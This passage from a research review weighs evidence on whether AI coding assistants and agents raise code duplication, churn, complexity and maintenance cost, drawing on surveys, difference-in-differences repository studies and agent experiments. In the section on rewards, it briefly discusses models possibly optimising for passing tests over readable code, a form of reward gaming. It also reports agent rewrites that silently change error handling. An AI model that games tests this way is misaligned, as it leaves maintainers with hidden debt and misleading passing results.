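In the 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, meaning less reliable releases, but also with faster code reviews and better documentation. The fall in stability is in the direction GitClear predicted, but it is an association in survey answers, and it compares teams that use more or less AI rather than one year with the next.

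This finding has also changed as people passed it on. GitClear's notes on presenting its 2025 research (GitClear, 2025) describe it as an 8% increase in defects, and Harding's 2026 report describes it as "roughly 15%" more defects. The original finding was a 7.2% fall in stability, which is not the same as an increase in defects. A release can fail because of a bad configuration or a botched database change, and many defects never cause a failed release.

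GitClear's list of research gives DORA's 2025 estimates of AI's effect as 0.1 on instability and 0.17 on individual effectiveness. The list writes these as multiples ("0.1x") but describes both as increases, so they are most likely standardised effects. An effect of 0.1 would then mean that a typical increase in AI use goes with a tenth of a typical increase in instability, which is a small effect in the same direction as the year before.

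Maric argues that GitClear's trends help explain why release stability fell. The argument assumes that copied or churned code leads to failed releases, a link that neither GitClear nor DORA measured. Very large changes, which reviewers find hard to check, could also make releases less stable, even if the amount of copied code stayed the same. A later section covers the effects of duplication and churn.

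DX's newsletter, Engineering Enablement (2026), reports its newer survey data from more than 500 companies. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, developers' ratings of how easily they could understand and modify their code rose 3.8%, while their confidence that a change would not break something fell 6.1%. The two measures had usually moved together. The fall in confidence fits DORA's results, but the rise in the maintainability ratings conflicts with GitClear's. That rise may partly reflect the changing idea of maintainability that Houck described.

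## Studies that compare AI-adopting projects with controls

Several research teams have compared projects that adopted an AI coding tool with similar projects that did not, a comparison GitClear's data lack.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a group of projects adopts an AI tool in January, and the average complexity of their code rises from 1,000 in December to 1,500 in June. Similar projects that never adopt the tool go from 900 to 1,200 over the same months. Complexity grew by a factor of 1.5 in the adopting projects and 1.33 in the others, so the *difference-in-differences* estimate of the tool's effect is 1.5 / 1.33 = 1.125, a rise of 12.5%. Looking only at the adopters would give an estimate of 50%. Comparing the two groups only in June would give 25%, but the adopters' code was already 11% more complex in December.

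The 12.5% estimate rests on the *parallel-trends assumption* that, without the tool, the adopters' code would have grown in complexity at the same rate as the others'. If the adopters were young companies about to launch a product, their code's complexity might have grown by half even without the tool. The tool's true effect would then be zero, and the 12.5% would be due to the launch.

Researchers can't observe how adopting projects would have changed without the tool, so they check whether adopters and controls followed similar trends before adoption. Similar earlier trends make it more believable that the two groups would have kept moving together without the tool, but can't prove it. For example, a team may start using a tool in the same month it starts a big push on a new feature, and its earlier months would look normal.

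### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of this kind. It covers 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers found the projects by searching for Cursor configuration files and used the first commit of such a file as the adoption date. All the projects had at least 10 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), and most were small, with a median of 3 contributors.

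They then picked 1,380 control projects that used the same programming languages and looked about as likely to adopt, based on their activity over the previous six months. For both groups, they collected monthly figures up to August 2025 and measured quality with SonarQube, a static analysis tool.

Because the projects adopted Cursor at different times, He and colleagues used a method that predicts each adopter's figures from months without Cursor:

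$$\hat Y_{it}(0) = \hat\mu_i + \hat\lambda_t + \hat\Gamma' Z_{it}$$

$\hat Y_{it}(0)$ is the predicted value, on a logarithmic scale, for project $i$ in month $t$ if it had not adopted Cursor. $\hat\mu_i$ is the project's usual level, $\hat\lambda_t$ is a shift that all projects share in that month, and $Z_{it}$ contains variables that change over time, such as lines of code and number of contributors. The estimated effect is the average gap between the observed values and these predictions.

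Lines added rose by an average of 28.6%, but nearly all of the increase came in the first two months. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected. The number of commits did not change significantly on average. Static analysis warnings rose by 30.3% and cognitive complexity by 41.6%, and both stayed high after the increase in new code had ended. Duplicated-line density, the percentage of a project's lines that are duplicates, rose by 7.0%, which was not statistically significant.

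Larger projects have more warnings, so part of the increase could come from the amount of code rather than its quality. In a separate monthly model that allows for the growth of the codebase, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by 9%. This 9% and the 41.6% measure different things, because the monthly model takes the previous month's complexity as given. He et al. conclude that Cursor may not produce more warnings than other projects would have if they grew equally fast, but that growth does not fully explain the extra complexity.

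They also sorted a sample of 195,010 warnings into 20 categories. After adoption, new warnings per project per month rose in 16 of them, most of all for naming conventions and for leftovers such as unused variables and commented-out code. Warnings about error handling rose from 5.3 to 6.4 a month. This sample has no control group, so it can't show that Cursor caused the increases.

### Does the extra complexity slow projects down?

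He and colleagues tested whether complexity and warnings in one month predict fewer lines added in the next. Something that affects both at once, such as a rushed release, could create a false link, so their model isolates the part of this month's complexity that can be predicted from the project's figures two and three months earlier.

Increases in code complexity and in warnings were both followed by less new code. According to the paper's text, doubling complexity cuts lines added by 64.5%, and doubling warnings cuts them by 50.3%. The coefficients in the paper's table imply smaller effects. All the variables are on a logarithmic scale, so the coefficient of −0.718 for complexity means that doubling complexity multiplies lines added by $2^{-0.718} = 0.61$, a fall of 39%. The coefficient for warnings is −0.588, which gives a fall of 33%.

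At those rates, the 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce lines added by about 22%, which is far too little to bring output from three to five times its normal level back to normal within two months. He and colleagues agree that debt alone can't explain the fall, and suspect that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, got frustrated and stopped using it. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor files, the gain in output persisted.

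### Checks on the Cursor result

A configuration file shows that someone tried Cursor, but not how much the team used it. He et al. therefore repeated the analysis on projects where the people who edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits, and the effects on quality were larger. The effects were weaker but still present in an analysis limited to months with some activity, which rules out abandoned projects as the cause. The effects were stronger in projects with no trace of other AI tools. These results are what one would expect if Cursor caused the change.

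The result is much less secure when the statistical method changes. An appendix compares three ways of computing the difference-in-differences:

| Outcome | Main method | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | −10.5% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | −3.8% (not significant) |
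| Duplicated-line density | +7.0% (not significant) | +1.6% (not significant) | −0.3% (not significant) |

Two-way fixed effects, an older method, can give wrong estimates when projects adopt AI at different times. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method avoids this by estimating the effect separately for each month's adopters and then averaging. Estimates from this method show no rise in warnings or complexity.

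He and colleagues offer two explanations. First, many of the monthly groups contain fewer than 100 projects, so their estimates are noisy. Second, the Callaway and Sant'Anna method adjusts only for what projects looked like before adoption, while the other two methods also adjust for later changes in measures such as lines of code.

Noise alone doesn't seem to explain the disagreement between the two methods. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% range for complexity is roughly −23% to +20% with the Callaway and Sant'Anna method and +27% to +57% with the main method, so the two don't overlap. The ranges for warnings don't overlap either. Adjusting for later lines of code is also debatable, because Cursor itself changes how much code a project has. He and colleagues say they can't settle the disagreement and urge caution about the quality findings, but people who cite the 41.6% figure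 rarely mention this.

### Projects that adopted autonomous agents

Cursor runs inside a developer's editor. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same main method to agents that open whole pull requests, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. They dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent and required at least 10 such pull requests per project.

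They also split the projects by earlier AI use and gave each group its own controls. They found no trace of an AI code editor in 401 *agent-first* projects. Another 117 *IDE-first* projects had used one before their first agent pull request (an IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with other tools built in).

| Outcome | Agent-first | IDE-first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36.3% | +3.1% (not significant) |
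| Lines added | +76.6% | −6.3% (not significant) |
| Static analysis warnings | +17.7% | +19.0% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Duplicated-line density | +7.9% (not significant) | −0.9% (not significant) |
| Comment density | +4.3% (not significant) | +22.3% |

Complexity rose in both groups, even though IDE-first projects did not write more code. This is evidence against the idea that complexity grows only because AI produces more code. But the IDE-first group has only 73 controls, and its complexity was already significantly higher than predicted two months before the projects adopted agents. Agarwal and colleagues call such early gaps concerning, though they don't see a sustained trend. If complexity was already growing, agents can't have caused all of the increase.

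In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these projects, separating those that had files of instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards or rules of behaviour, from those that did not. Among agent-first projects, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them. Warnings rose by 24% without them and by 14% with them.

Duplication rose significantly in both kinds of project, by 15.4% without instructions and 14.2% with them. These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier paper's estimate of 7.9% for agent-first projects as a whole, because the overall estimate should normally fall between those for the two groups, as it does here for complexity and warnings. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues kept the same estimation method and lost only 9 of the 518 adopting projects, which could hardly explain the gap. Until someone explains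 it, the finding of "no significant effect on duplication" is less certain than it looked in the first two papers.

The instructions may not have caused the smaller rise in complexity. Careful teams are more likely to write them and may also use better models. Only 3.8% of the agent-first projects with instructions had committed them before the month they adopted agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test.

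### AI-written code next to human-written code

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares pieces of code instead of whole projects. It identifies functions and files that developers say in comments were written by AI, and matches each with human code of similar length from the same project, written before the project's first known use of AI.

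Most structural differences between the human and AI code were tiny. The human code had more duplicated lines (27.6% against 14.3%), mainly because of copies in different files. But people changed the AI code more often over the following 90 days, and it took longer to stabilize, though a small subset of commits caused most of this.

The duplication result is probably weak evidence about agents that ignore existing helpers. Mao and colleagues worried that taking two human samples for each AI sample would by itself raise human duplication, though it did not change the result. This would be a concern only if their tool looked for copies within each collected set of code, not across whole projects. If so, it would miss `to_date` in the date example, because the original `parse_date` is human code and would not be in the AI set. Most of the AI code also came from general-purpose chatbots such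 as ChatGPT, and developers who label their AI code may be more careful than those who don't.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, cover far more code but have no human comparison. They ran static analysis before and after 302,600 commits that carried an AI tool's signature. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the problems were still there in the latest version of the project. The most common problem was an overly broad block for catching errors, the pattern behind GitClear's error masking. They left out human commits because these may contain unlabelled AI code, so it is unclear whether 22.7% is high.

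They also report that AI commits fixed slightly more code smells (signs of poor maintainability) than they introduced, 439,817 against 432,748. The counting rules favour that result, because a new problem counts only if it is on a line that the commit changed, but an old problem counts as fixed whenever it disappears from a file. The 1.6% margin could easily come from this difference in counting. For correctness and security problems, AI commits introduced more than they fixed. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) compares agents with one another, using a similar before-and-after analysis of 1,210 of their merged bug fixes in 206 Python projects.

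Studies of what happens to code after merging have mixed results. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), functions and other named elements added by agents were removed after a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for those added by humans. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the human rate, and *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that projects reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits.

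Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show how much of the conflict comes from method. They followed 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects and varied nine choices, such as whether renaming a variable counts as a change. Code from developer-supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code under nearly every choice.

In 15 of 22 analyses across projects, Rahman and colleagues found that people changed code from Devin, the more autonomous agent, sooner than human code. But one commit often changes many lines of the same project, so those lines are not independent evidence. When the researchers corrected for this, the number fell to 3. They found no difference in any analysis that compared code only within the same project.

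Even a clear result on code survival would not show whether the code is maintainable. Developers rarely revert a patch that works, so the copy patch in the date example would look like a success in all of these studies. A second parser can survive for years because nobody knows it is there.

### Why duplication looks different from GitClear's figures

GitClear found large increases in code copying, while He and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues found no significant change. These findings can all be true for several reasons.

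GitClear measures copying among changed lines, while SonarQube's density covers the whole project, including code written years ago. Suppose a project has 100,000 lines, 10% of them duplicates, and adds 10,000 more. If 17% of the new lines are duplicates, the project now has 11,700 duplicated lines out of 110,000, or 10.6%. Copying among new lines has risen by 70%, but density has risen by only about 6%. He and colleagues estimated a 7.0% rise in density, with a 95% range of roughly −2% to +17%, which is too wide to distinguish this project from one where copying had not changed.

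Duplication density is also a share of all lines, so the number of duplicated lines can grow while density stays the same. If the same project grew from 100,000 to 130,000 lines with density fixed at 10%, developers would have 3,000 more duplicated lines to keep consistent.

The tools also detect different kinds of copies. SonarQube usually reports duplication only when at least 10 statements in a row, or 100 tokens, are identical. GitClear would count the `to_date` parser pasted into three report files, but it is much too short for SonarQube to report. Both tools miss rewritten logic (covered in a later section on agents' pull requests). An agent that rewrites helpers instead of pasting them could therefore fill a project with repeated logic without raising the project's duplication density.

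The projects also differ. Most of the lines in GitClear's first report came from companies, while the controlled studies cover public projects, many of them tiny. He et al. suggest that compulsory reviews and quality teams might catch more problems in companies, but company developers can't drop a tool their employer requires.

Difference-in-differences removes any change that adopters and controls share, and many of the controls probably used Copilot or ChatGPT without leaving a trace. If AI increased code copying everywhere, GitClear's figures would include the whole increase, while the controlled studies would measure only what Cursor or an agent added.

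### Repository data as evidence about rewards

He et al. suggest that models may write needlessly complicated code "perhaps because training objectives prioritize passing tests" over readability, but their data don't test this explanation. A project that adopts Cursor gets a model, the software around it, a new way of working and often a faster pace in the same month, so the estimated 41.6% is the combined effect of these changes.

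That rise in complexity could come from a reward based only on passing tests, from the human code the model was first trained on, from a tool that gives the model too little of the project to read, or from developers who merge large changes without reading them. Every adopter in these studies used a finished commercial model, and He and colleagues don't know which model or version each project used, so they can't compare models trained in different ways. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues list the model's capability among the things they could not observe.

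*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a registered study with no results yet. Agents will fix issues that developers already fixed before 2021, starting from the same old code, which would remove the influence of a hurried user. The researchers will compare the two sets of fixes with static analysis and track how technical debt builds up across releases.

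Because the agent and the developer start from the same place, differences in which projects adopt AI don't affect the comparison. But the models may have seen the original fixes during training, since the projects are well known and the fixes are old. The three models also come from different companies and differ in much more than their rewards, so the study can show whether agents' code is worse than people's, but not why.

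Isolating the effect of the reward would require two versions of one model that differ only in their rewards, such as Xiaomi's smaller MiMo model trained with and without the quality grader. If a company randomly assigned one version or the other to projects using the same coding tool and measured the code a year later, rushed developers and careless reviews would affect both groups equally.

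## Do duplication, churn and complexity predict maintenance cost for people?

Repository studies count copied lines, rewritten lines and branches. These counts matter if code that scores badly takes people longer to change, or breaks more often when they change it. Researchers have tested this mostly on code written before AI assistants existed, and only recently on code written with AI.

### Copies that drift apart

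In the date example, harm comes when somebody adds support for slashes to one parser and forgets the other. *Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues, 2009) looked for this kind of mistake in five working systems: three C# programs at the insurer Munich Re, a 17-year-old Cobol system at a life insurer, and an open-source Java project. The researchers' tool searched for passages of at least ten statements (20 in Cobol) that matched apart from names and a few edits, so it could find copies that had diverged. The researchers discarded false matches, and the systems' developers then said whether each remaining difference was deliberate and, if not, whether it was a fault.

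Of 1,427 groups of copied code, 724 contained copies that differed. Developers judged that 203 of these groups differed by accident and that 107 of the 203, about half, contained a fault in software already in use. Seventeen of the faults could crash the program or lose data, 44 caused wrong behaviour that users could see, and 46 had effects users would not notice, such as a small memory leak.

Juergens and colleagues conclude that inconsistent copies are a major source of faults, which goes further than their data supports. They found an average of 48 faults per thousand inconsistent lines. They had no overall fault counts for the same systems, so they compared this with a typical range for software of 0.1 to 50. The five systems contain about 1.74 million lines in total, so the 107 faults found in inconsistent copies amount to 0.06 per thousand lines. If the systems had even one fault per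 thousand lines overall, inconsistent copies would account for only about 6% of the faults.

Only about one group in 13 contained a confirmed fault, so a reward with a flat penalty for copying would penalise about 12 groups without a confirmed fault for every group that had one. Those 12 may still take developers extra time, because they have to find and edit every copy. Juergens and Deissenboeck (2010), in *How Much is a Clone?*, concede that researchers could not yet measure how much maintenance effort this adds, and propose a model for estimating it.

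The Cobol system had the fewest accidental differences. Its maintainers explained that copying is so common in Cobol that they routinely search for duplicates when they change anything. This prevents faults but adds work to every change.

### Most bugs are outside copied code

In *Clones*, Rahman, Bird and Devanbu (2010) started with 4,743 fixed bugs from four C projects: the Apache web server, the Nautilus file manager, the Evolution email program and the Gimp image editor. For each bug, they identified the old lines that the fix changed or removed and checked whether they were in a copied passage in a snapshot from before the fix.

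In three of the projects, at least 80% of the bugs involved no copied code, and in Gimp the share was close to 80%. Copied lines made up 8% to 22% of the projects on average, and a significantly smaller share of the buggy code. One Nautilus file had 4,552 lines, 2,779 of them copied. Developers fixed 58 bugs in that file over the life of the project, none of which involved copied code.

Two features of the method that Rahman, Bird and Devanbu used could hide the kind of fault that Juergens and colleagues found. First, they ignored lines that a fix added, since new lines could not have caused the bug. But when copies have come to differ, the faulty one typically lacks a check that the other has, and the fix adds it. Second, their main settings required copies to be at least 99% similar, so a passage that had changed might no longer count as a copy. When they accepted shorter and less similar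 passages, the copied share of the buggy code rose, and its median no longer differed from the median for the project as a whole.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Developers often copy code that already works, and while the copies stay alike, they seem to be no buggier than other code. The risk comes from the smaller number of copies that someone changes without knowing about the others. Neither study timed developers, so they show little about how long it takes to maintain copies that never cause a bug.

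### Copies worth keeping

Kapser and Godfrey (2008), in *"Cloning considered harmful" considered harmful*, argue that developers often copy for good reasons. They took samples of copied code from Apache and from Gnumeric, a spreadsheet program, and judged whether each copy helped or harmed the system. The abstract reports that as many as 71% of copies had a positive effect, but that is the best of four samples:

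| Sample | Groups judged | Good | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache, copies of 30 tokens or more | 59 | 71% | 14% |
| Apache, copies of 60 tokens or more | 93 | 42% | 39% |
| Gnumeric, copies of 30 tokens or more | 70 | 33% | 57% |
| Gnumeric, copies of 60 tokens or more | 71 | 46% | 42% |

(A token here is a single name, number or symbol in the code. The remaining copies were incidental or harmless. For the last row, the published total is 58% good, but it includes eight copies that the same table lists as incidental.)

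The kind of copy mattered more than the overall share. All 19 copies that adapted code to a different operating system counted as good, because the versions had to evolve separately. But 25 of 33 identical snippets were judged harmful, mostly because they were complete pieces of logic that an ordinary shared function could replace. The `to_date` parser is a copy of this second kind.

One of the two researchers made all these judgements by reading the code and inferring why someone had copied it, so they are expert opinion rather than measured cost. Godfrey and Kapser (2021), in *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!*, still recommend judging each copy by the developer's intent, the likely risk and the means of managing it, which a tool that counts matching lines doesn't measure.

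Even an accurate count of copies would overstate how many need to be maintained together. *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, 2013) summarises earlier research, including a 2005 study of two Java projects in which only 36% of the copied code needed matching changes. It also lists a 2008 study in which at least half of the functions with copied code took more effort to change than functions without it, though that study estimated effort from how often functions changed, not from time.

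All of these studies also covered longer passages than the date example. The `to_date` function has two statements and fewer than 50 tokens, too short for the tools that Juergens's and Rahman's teams used. None of the tools described here would detect the rewritten version that calls `strptime`. If agents mostly repeat short helpers or rewrite existing logic, the older research provides little evidence of how that affects maintenance effort.

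### Churn and defects in Windows

The best-known evidence that churn predicts defects comes from Microsoft. In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, Nagappan and Ball (2005) measured how much the code changed between Windows Server 2003 and its first service pack. For each binary (compiled program file), they compared the amount of change with the number of defects per thousand lines. The study covered 2,465 binaries, compiled from 44.97 million lines of code.

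A model built from the raw amounts of change explained only about 5% of the variation in defect density. Changes measured relative to the size of the binary were much better predictors. The share of a binary's lines that were new or changed had a rank correlation of 0.88 with defect density, where 1 would mean that both rank the binaries in the same order. A set of such relative measures could separate fault-prone binaries from the rest with 89% accuracy.

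Part of that correlation may be arithmetic, because both measures are divided by the number of lines. Suppose two binaries each have 200 changed lines and two defects, but one has 1,000 lines and the other has 10,000. The small one has 20% churn and 2 defects per thousand lines, and the large one has 2% churn and 0.2 defects per thousand lines. The small binary is ten times higher on both measures, although the two have the same number of changed lines and defects. Some other measures, such as the share of a binary's files that changed, are not divided by lines and still correlated strongly (0.87), though they also depend on size.

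Heavy churn may also be a symptom of bad code rather than a cause, because difficult code needs more changes and has more defects, and a service pack exists partly to deliver fixes.

This result can't be applied to GitClear's churn figure, because Nagappan and Ball used an older definition of churn that counts every change between two releases, while GitClear counts only quick rewrites. Neither measure includes the hours maintainers spend on the code.

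### Timing people at work

Sjøberg and colleagues measured hours directly. They hired six professional developers to maintain four Java web systems that different companies had built to the same specification. Over three to four weeks, each developer did three tasks on one system and then repeated them on a second. A plug-in in the code editor logged the time spent on each file.

The study tested whether files with any of 12 code smells, such as a class that does far too much, took longer to maintain. After it adjusted for file size and number of changes, none of the smells was associated with significantly more time. One, a subclass that makes little use of what it inherits, was associated with less. File size and number of changes accounted for almost all the variation the model explained.

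This is the strongest direct evidence against using smells as a stand-in for maintenance cost, but adjusting for file size and number of changes may remove some of that cost. Bad structure can force a developer to make more edits, so comparing files with the same number of changes hides that part of the harm. Adjusting for size raises a similar problem, because files with smells were on average twice as long as files without, and a class can come to do too much by growing.

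The study also provides very little evidence about duplication. The only duplication smell it covered was repeated code in the branches of a conditional statement, with nine cases across the four systems. It did not look for helpers repeated in another file. Because it recorded time per file, any extra time caused by a second copy in another file would appear as ordinary time spent on that file.

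The result on size may be more important for coding agents. The four systems met the same specification but ranged from 4,983 to 26,679 lines of Java. If larger files take longer to maintain regardless of the smells they contain, then code that does the same job in more lines probably takes more work to maintain, even when an analysis tool finds nothing wrong with it. Sjøberg and colleagues recommend reducing code size and avoiding unnecessary changes ahead of removing smells.

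Later research has not settled the question. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies, reports that smells in a system's overall design predict faults more consistently than smells inside single functions, but that the separate effect of smells on measured maintenance effort remains inconsistent. The estimate by He and colleagues that rising complexity slows projects down suggests a real cost, but it measures lines added, not hours. Such metrics are also poor predictors of whether a later agent succeeds, which the next section covers.

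### Extending code that someone wrote with AI

The older studies of copying, churn and smells all used code that people wrote. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how AI-assisted code affects the people who maintain it. Developers first added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without, which produced 76 working solutions. Then 75 other developers each received a randomly chosen solution and extended it without AI. Nearly all the participants were professionals.

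| Second developers | AI-assisted code | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 40 | 35 |
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |

The people who inherited AI-assisted code finished sooner, but the 37-minute gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The 95% range runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, which is consistent with AI-assisted code taking anywhere from half the time to about a fifth longer to extend. The quality of the finished code, which Borg and colleagues scored with a measure called CodeHealth, also did not differ significantly.

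Borg and colleagues planned for 128 people in the experiment's second phase and assigned 225 to it, but only 75 finished, which gave a 17% chance of detecting a small increase in maintenance time. The other two-thirds never started, dropped out or failed the acceptance tests, so the times exclude anyone who gave up because the inherited code was too confusing. About half of all participants worked in several sittings, and many of them estimated their own times to the nearest half hour.

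Developers in the first phase used AI if they already preferred to, and the AI group had fewer advanced Java programmers. Less experienced programmers might write code that is harder to extend, with or without AI, although the statistical model adjusts for skill. The AI tools were mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, used between October 2024 and January 2025, and nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

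Only one later task followed each solution, soon after the first task. A single extension is enough to reveal code that is hard to read, but it is less likely to reveal duplicated logic unless the new task changes that logic.

A score like CodeHealth is risky to use in a reward because adding a lot of simple code can raise it while leaving people with more to maintain. CodeHealth averages over files and gives longer files more weight. The participant who added the most code with AI, 10,788 lines, got the second-highest score in the first phase, and about 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a large styling library. Most AI-assisted solutions were not bloated, though. The median one added 123 lines, compared with 166 without AI.

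Borg works for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth. A finding that AI damages code would probably have helped the company's sales, so the null result does not look like marketing.

### Upkeep of files that agents created

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents (Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin) with 508 created by people in the same 100 popular GitHub projects. Every file had at least six months of history after it was created.

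| Later commits | Agent-created files | Human-created files |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| Bug fixes | 181 (12%) | 284 (17%) |
| New features | 336 (22%) | 256 (15%) |
| Restructuring | 219 (14%) | 256 (15%) |
| Made by people | 83% | 93% |

Agent-created files got about half as many commits as human-created ones in the first month, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month on. Each later change also touched a smaller share of the file. Over the whole period, the agent-created files had about 0.36 bug fixes each and the human-created ones about 0.56. (An automatic classifier with 78% precision sorted the commits, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.)

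This result only suggests that code from agents needs less upkeep, because a commit count measures how often people returned to a file, not how long each visit took. Sawada and colleagues warn that some of the files may be unused, or that developers may avoid changing code they find hard to understand. They also did not control for the files' importance or complexity, and people may write the critical ones themselves.

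A forgotten copy also lowers the commit count. If a developer adds support for slashes to `parse_date` but overlooks the second parser in the report file, that file receives no commit until a user's report crashes and someone fixes it. The study also covers only new files, while the copy patch adds its function to an existing file.

### What developers say

In the DX survey described earlier, developers' ratings of how easily they could modify their code rose while their confidence in their changes fell. These ratings are opinions and don't measure hours spent on maintenance. DX also sells such measurements to engineering managers, so it benefits when they seem important.

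Still, hidden copies would produce this pattern. A developer who doesn't know about the second parser finds the slash request easy because it takes one edit in an obvious place, and discovers the problem only when reports crash. After a few such surprises, the developer would still find the code easy to modify but would trust each change less. Larger pull requests that nobody reads closely could produce the same ratings without any copying. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask developers which changes broke something, then check whether a forgotten copy was the cause.

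## Do later agents do worse on code that agents wrote?

Another agent often makes the next change to a file, and agents are much easier to test than people. Researchers can give an agent the same task on two versions of a project, one written by developers and one by an agent, and compare its success rates. Two experiments from 2026 did this. In both, the success rate was about five percentage points lower on agent-written code, but the results suggest different causes.

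The cause matters because an outcome reward probably penalizes only one of the two kinds of debt that Pan and colleagues distinguish. If the inherited code already fails tests from earlier tasks, the reward has probably penalized the agent that wrote it, but it wouldn't have penalized code that passes every test and is still harder to build on.

### Rewriting deleted functions

Patel and colleagues split ordinary benchmark tasks into two steps, using a method called CodeThread:

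1. They take the old code from a benchmark task and delete the bodies of some functions, keeping the names and parameters.
2. An agent gets a description of the missing functions and writes them again.
3. The agent's version stays in the experiment only if it passes all the pass-to-pass tests and still fails the fail-to-pass tests. It then does what the old code did, as far as the tests can tell, and the original issue is still open.
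4. The same model tries to fix the original issue twice, once in the developers' code and once in the agent's version. The benchmark's own tests score both attempts.

In the date example, this would mean deleting the body of `parse_date`, letting an agent rewrite it, running the project's tests, and then asking for support for slashes.

The experiment used four models and 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. Success on agent-written code, minus success on human-written code, came out as follows for the tasks that all four models reached (percentage points):

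| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Twelve of the sixteen comparisons favour human code, three favour agent code and one is a tie. Most of these figures mean little by themselves, because every difference in the Multilingual row amounts to a single task and FeatBench has only 16 tasks.

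Each model had one attempt per version, so luck also moves the results. Across the whole experiment, about 18% of the paired attempts ended differently on the two versions. If $d$ is that share and $n$ is the number of tasks, the 95% margin for a difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{d/n}$$

The margins are 5 points for SWE-bench Pro, 8 for SWE-bench Verified, 15 for Multilingual and 21 for FeatBench. Only three of the sixteen differences exceed their margin, all on SWE-bench Pro, where edits are longer and span several files.

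The combined result is much less likely to be due to chance. The full tables, which include tasks that only some models reached, contain about 2,500 pairs, and success falls from roughly 53% on human code to 48% on agent code. The two versions gave different outcomes in 454 pairs, and in about 292 of those (64.3%) the agent succeeded only on the human code. Chance alone would split them about evenly.

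### Changed error handling

Patel and colleagues then tested whether cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and two measures of size predict which version wins in those pairs, using the 405 with complete data. They compared the agent's and the developers' versions of the inherited functions on each measure. None of the four predicted the winner, with odds ratios from 0.92 to 1.03, where 1 means no relationship. However, the 95% interval for cyclomatic complexity runs from 0.53 to 1.61, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect.

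Changes to input checks and error handling did predict when human code would win, with an odds ratio of 1.83 (95% range 1.15 to 2.92). If human code would otherwise win 60% of the differing pairs, it would win about 73% at this ratio. A language model labelled these changes. People confirmed 48 of 50 sampled labels, and a second model's labels gave a similar ratio of 1.70.

In one C project, for example, the developers' function returns zero when an operation fails, so the calling code can detect the failure. If the error message contains certain keywords, the agent's version prints the message and continues. In a TypeScript project, the agent gave a menu option a "disabled" setting that the developers' version lacks. A dialog then never opened, and all nine tests for the follow-on task failed.

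The date parser could go wrong in the same way. The developers' `parse_date` raises an error on "tomorrow" because the text doesn't split into three parts. An agent's rewrite might return `None` instead, and every test that uses a real date would still pass. If the next task is to show users a message about bad dates, an agent might write code that catches an error the function no longer raises.

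Code like this behaves differently from the original in a case that no test covered, but it isn't hard to read or change, so it is closer to an undiscovered bug than to Cunningham's kind of debt.

A second labelling step checked whether such differences caused the later failures. In 292 pairs, the later agent succeeded only on the human code. The agent-written version had a real difference in 262 of these, and the labelling model traced the failing test to that difference in 54, or 18% of the 292. Luck must also account for many of these pairs. In another 162 pairs, the later agent succeeded only on the agent-written code. If those were all luck, about as many of the 292 would be too, leaving about 130 for the inherited code to explain. The 54 traced failures would be about 40% of those.

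The features together explain little of the variation. Agents also tended to do worse on agent-written code when their second edit there was longer than the edit on human code, but the longer edit could as easily be a result of the agent's difficulty as a cause of it.

The experiment hardly tests duplication. The published sample description of a missing function lists the steps to implement and names the existing helpers to call, so an agent that pasted in a copy of a helper would be ignoring its instructions. The measured features also don't include a count of copies.

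### Continuing from their own patches

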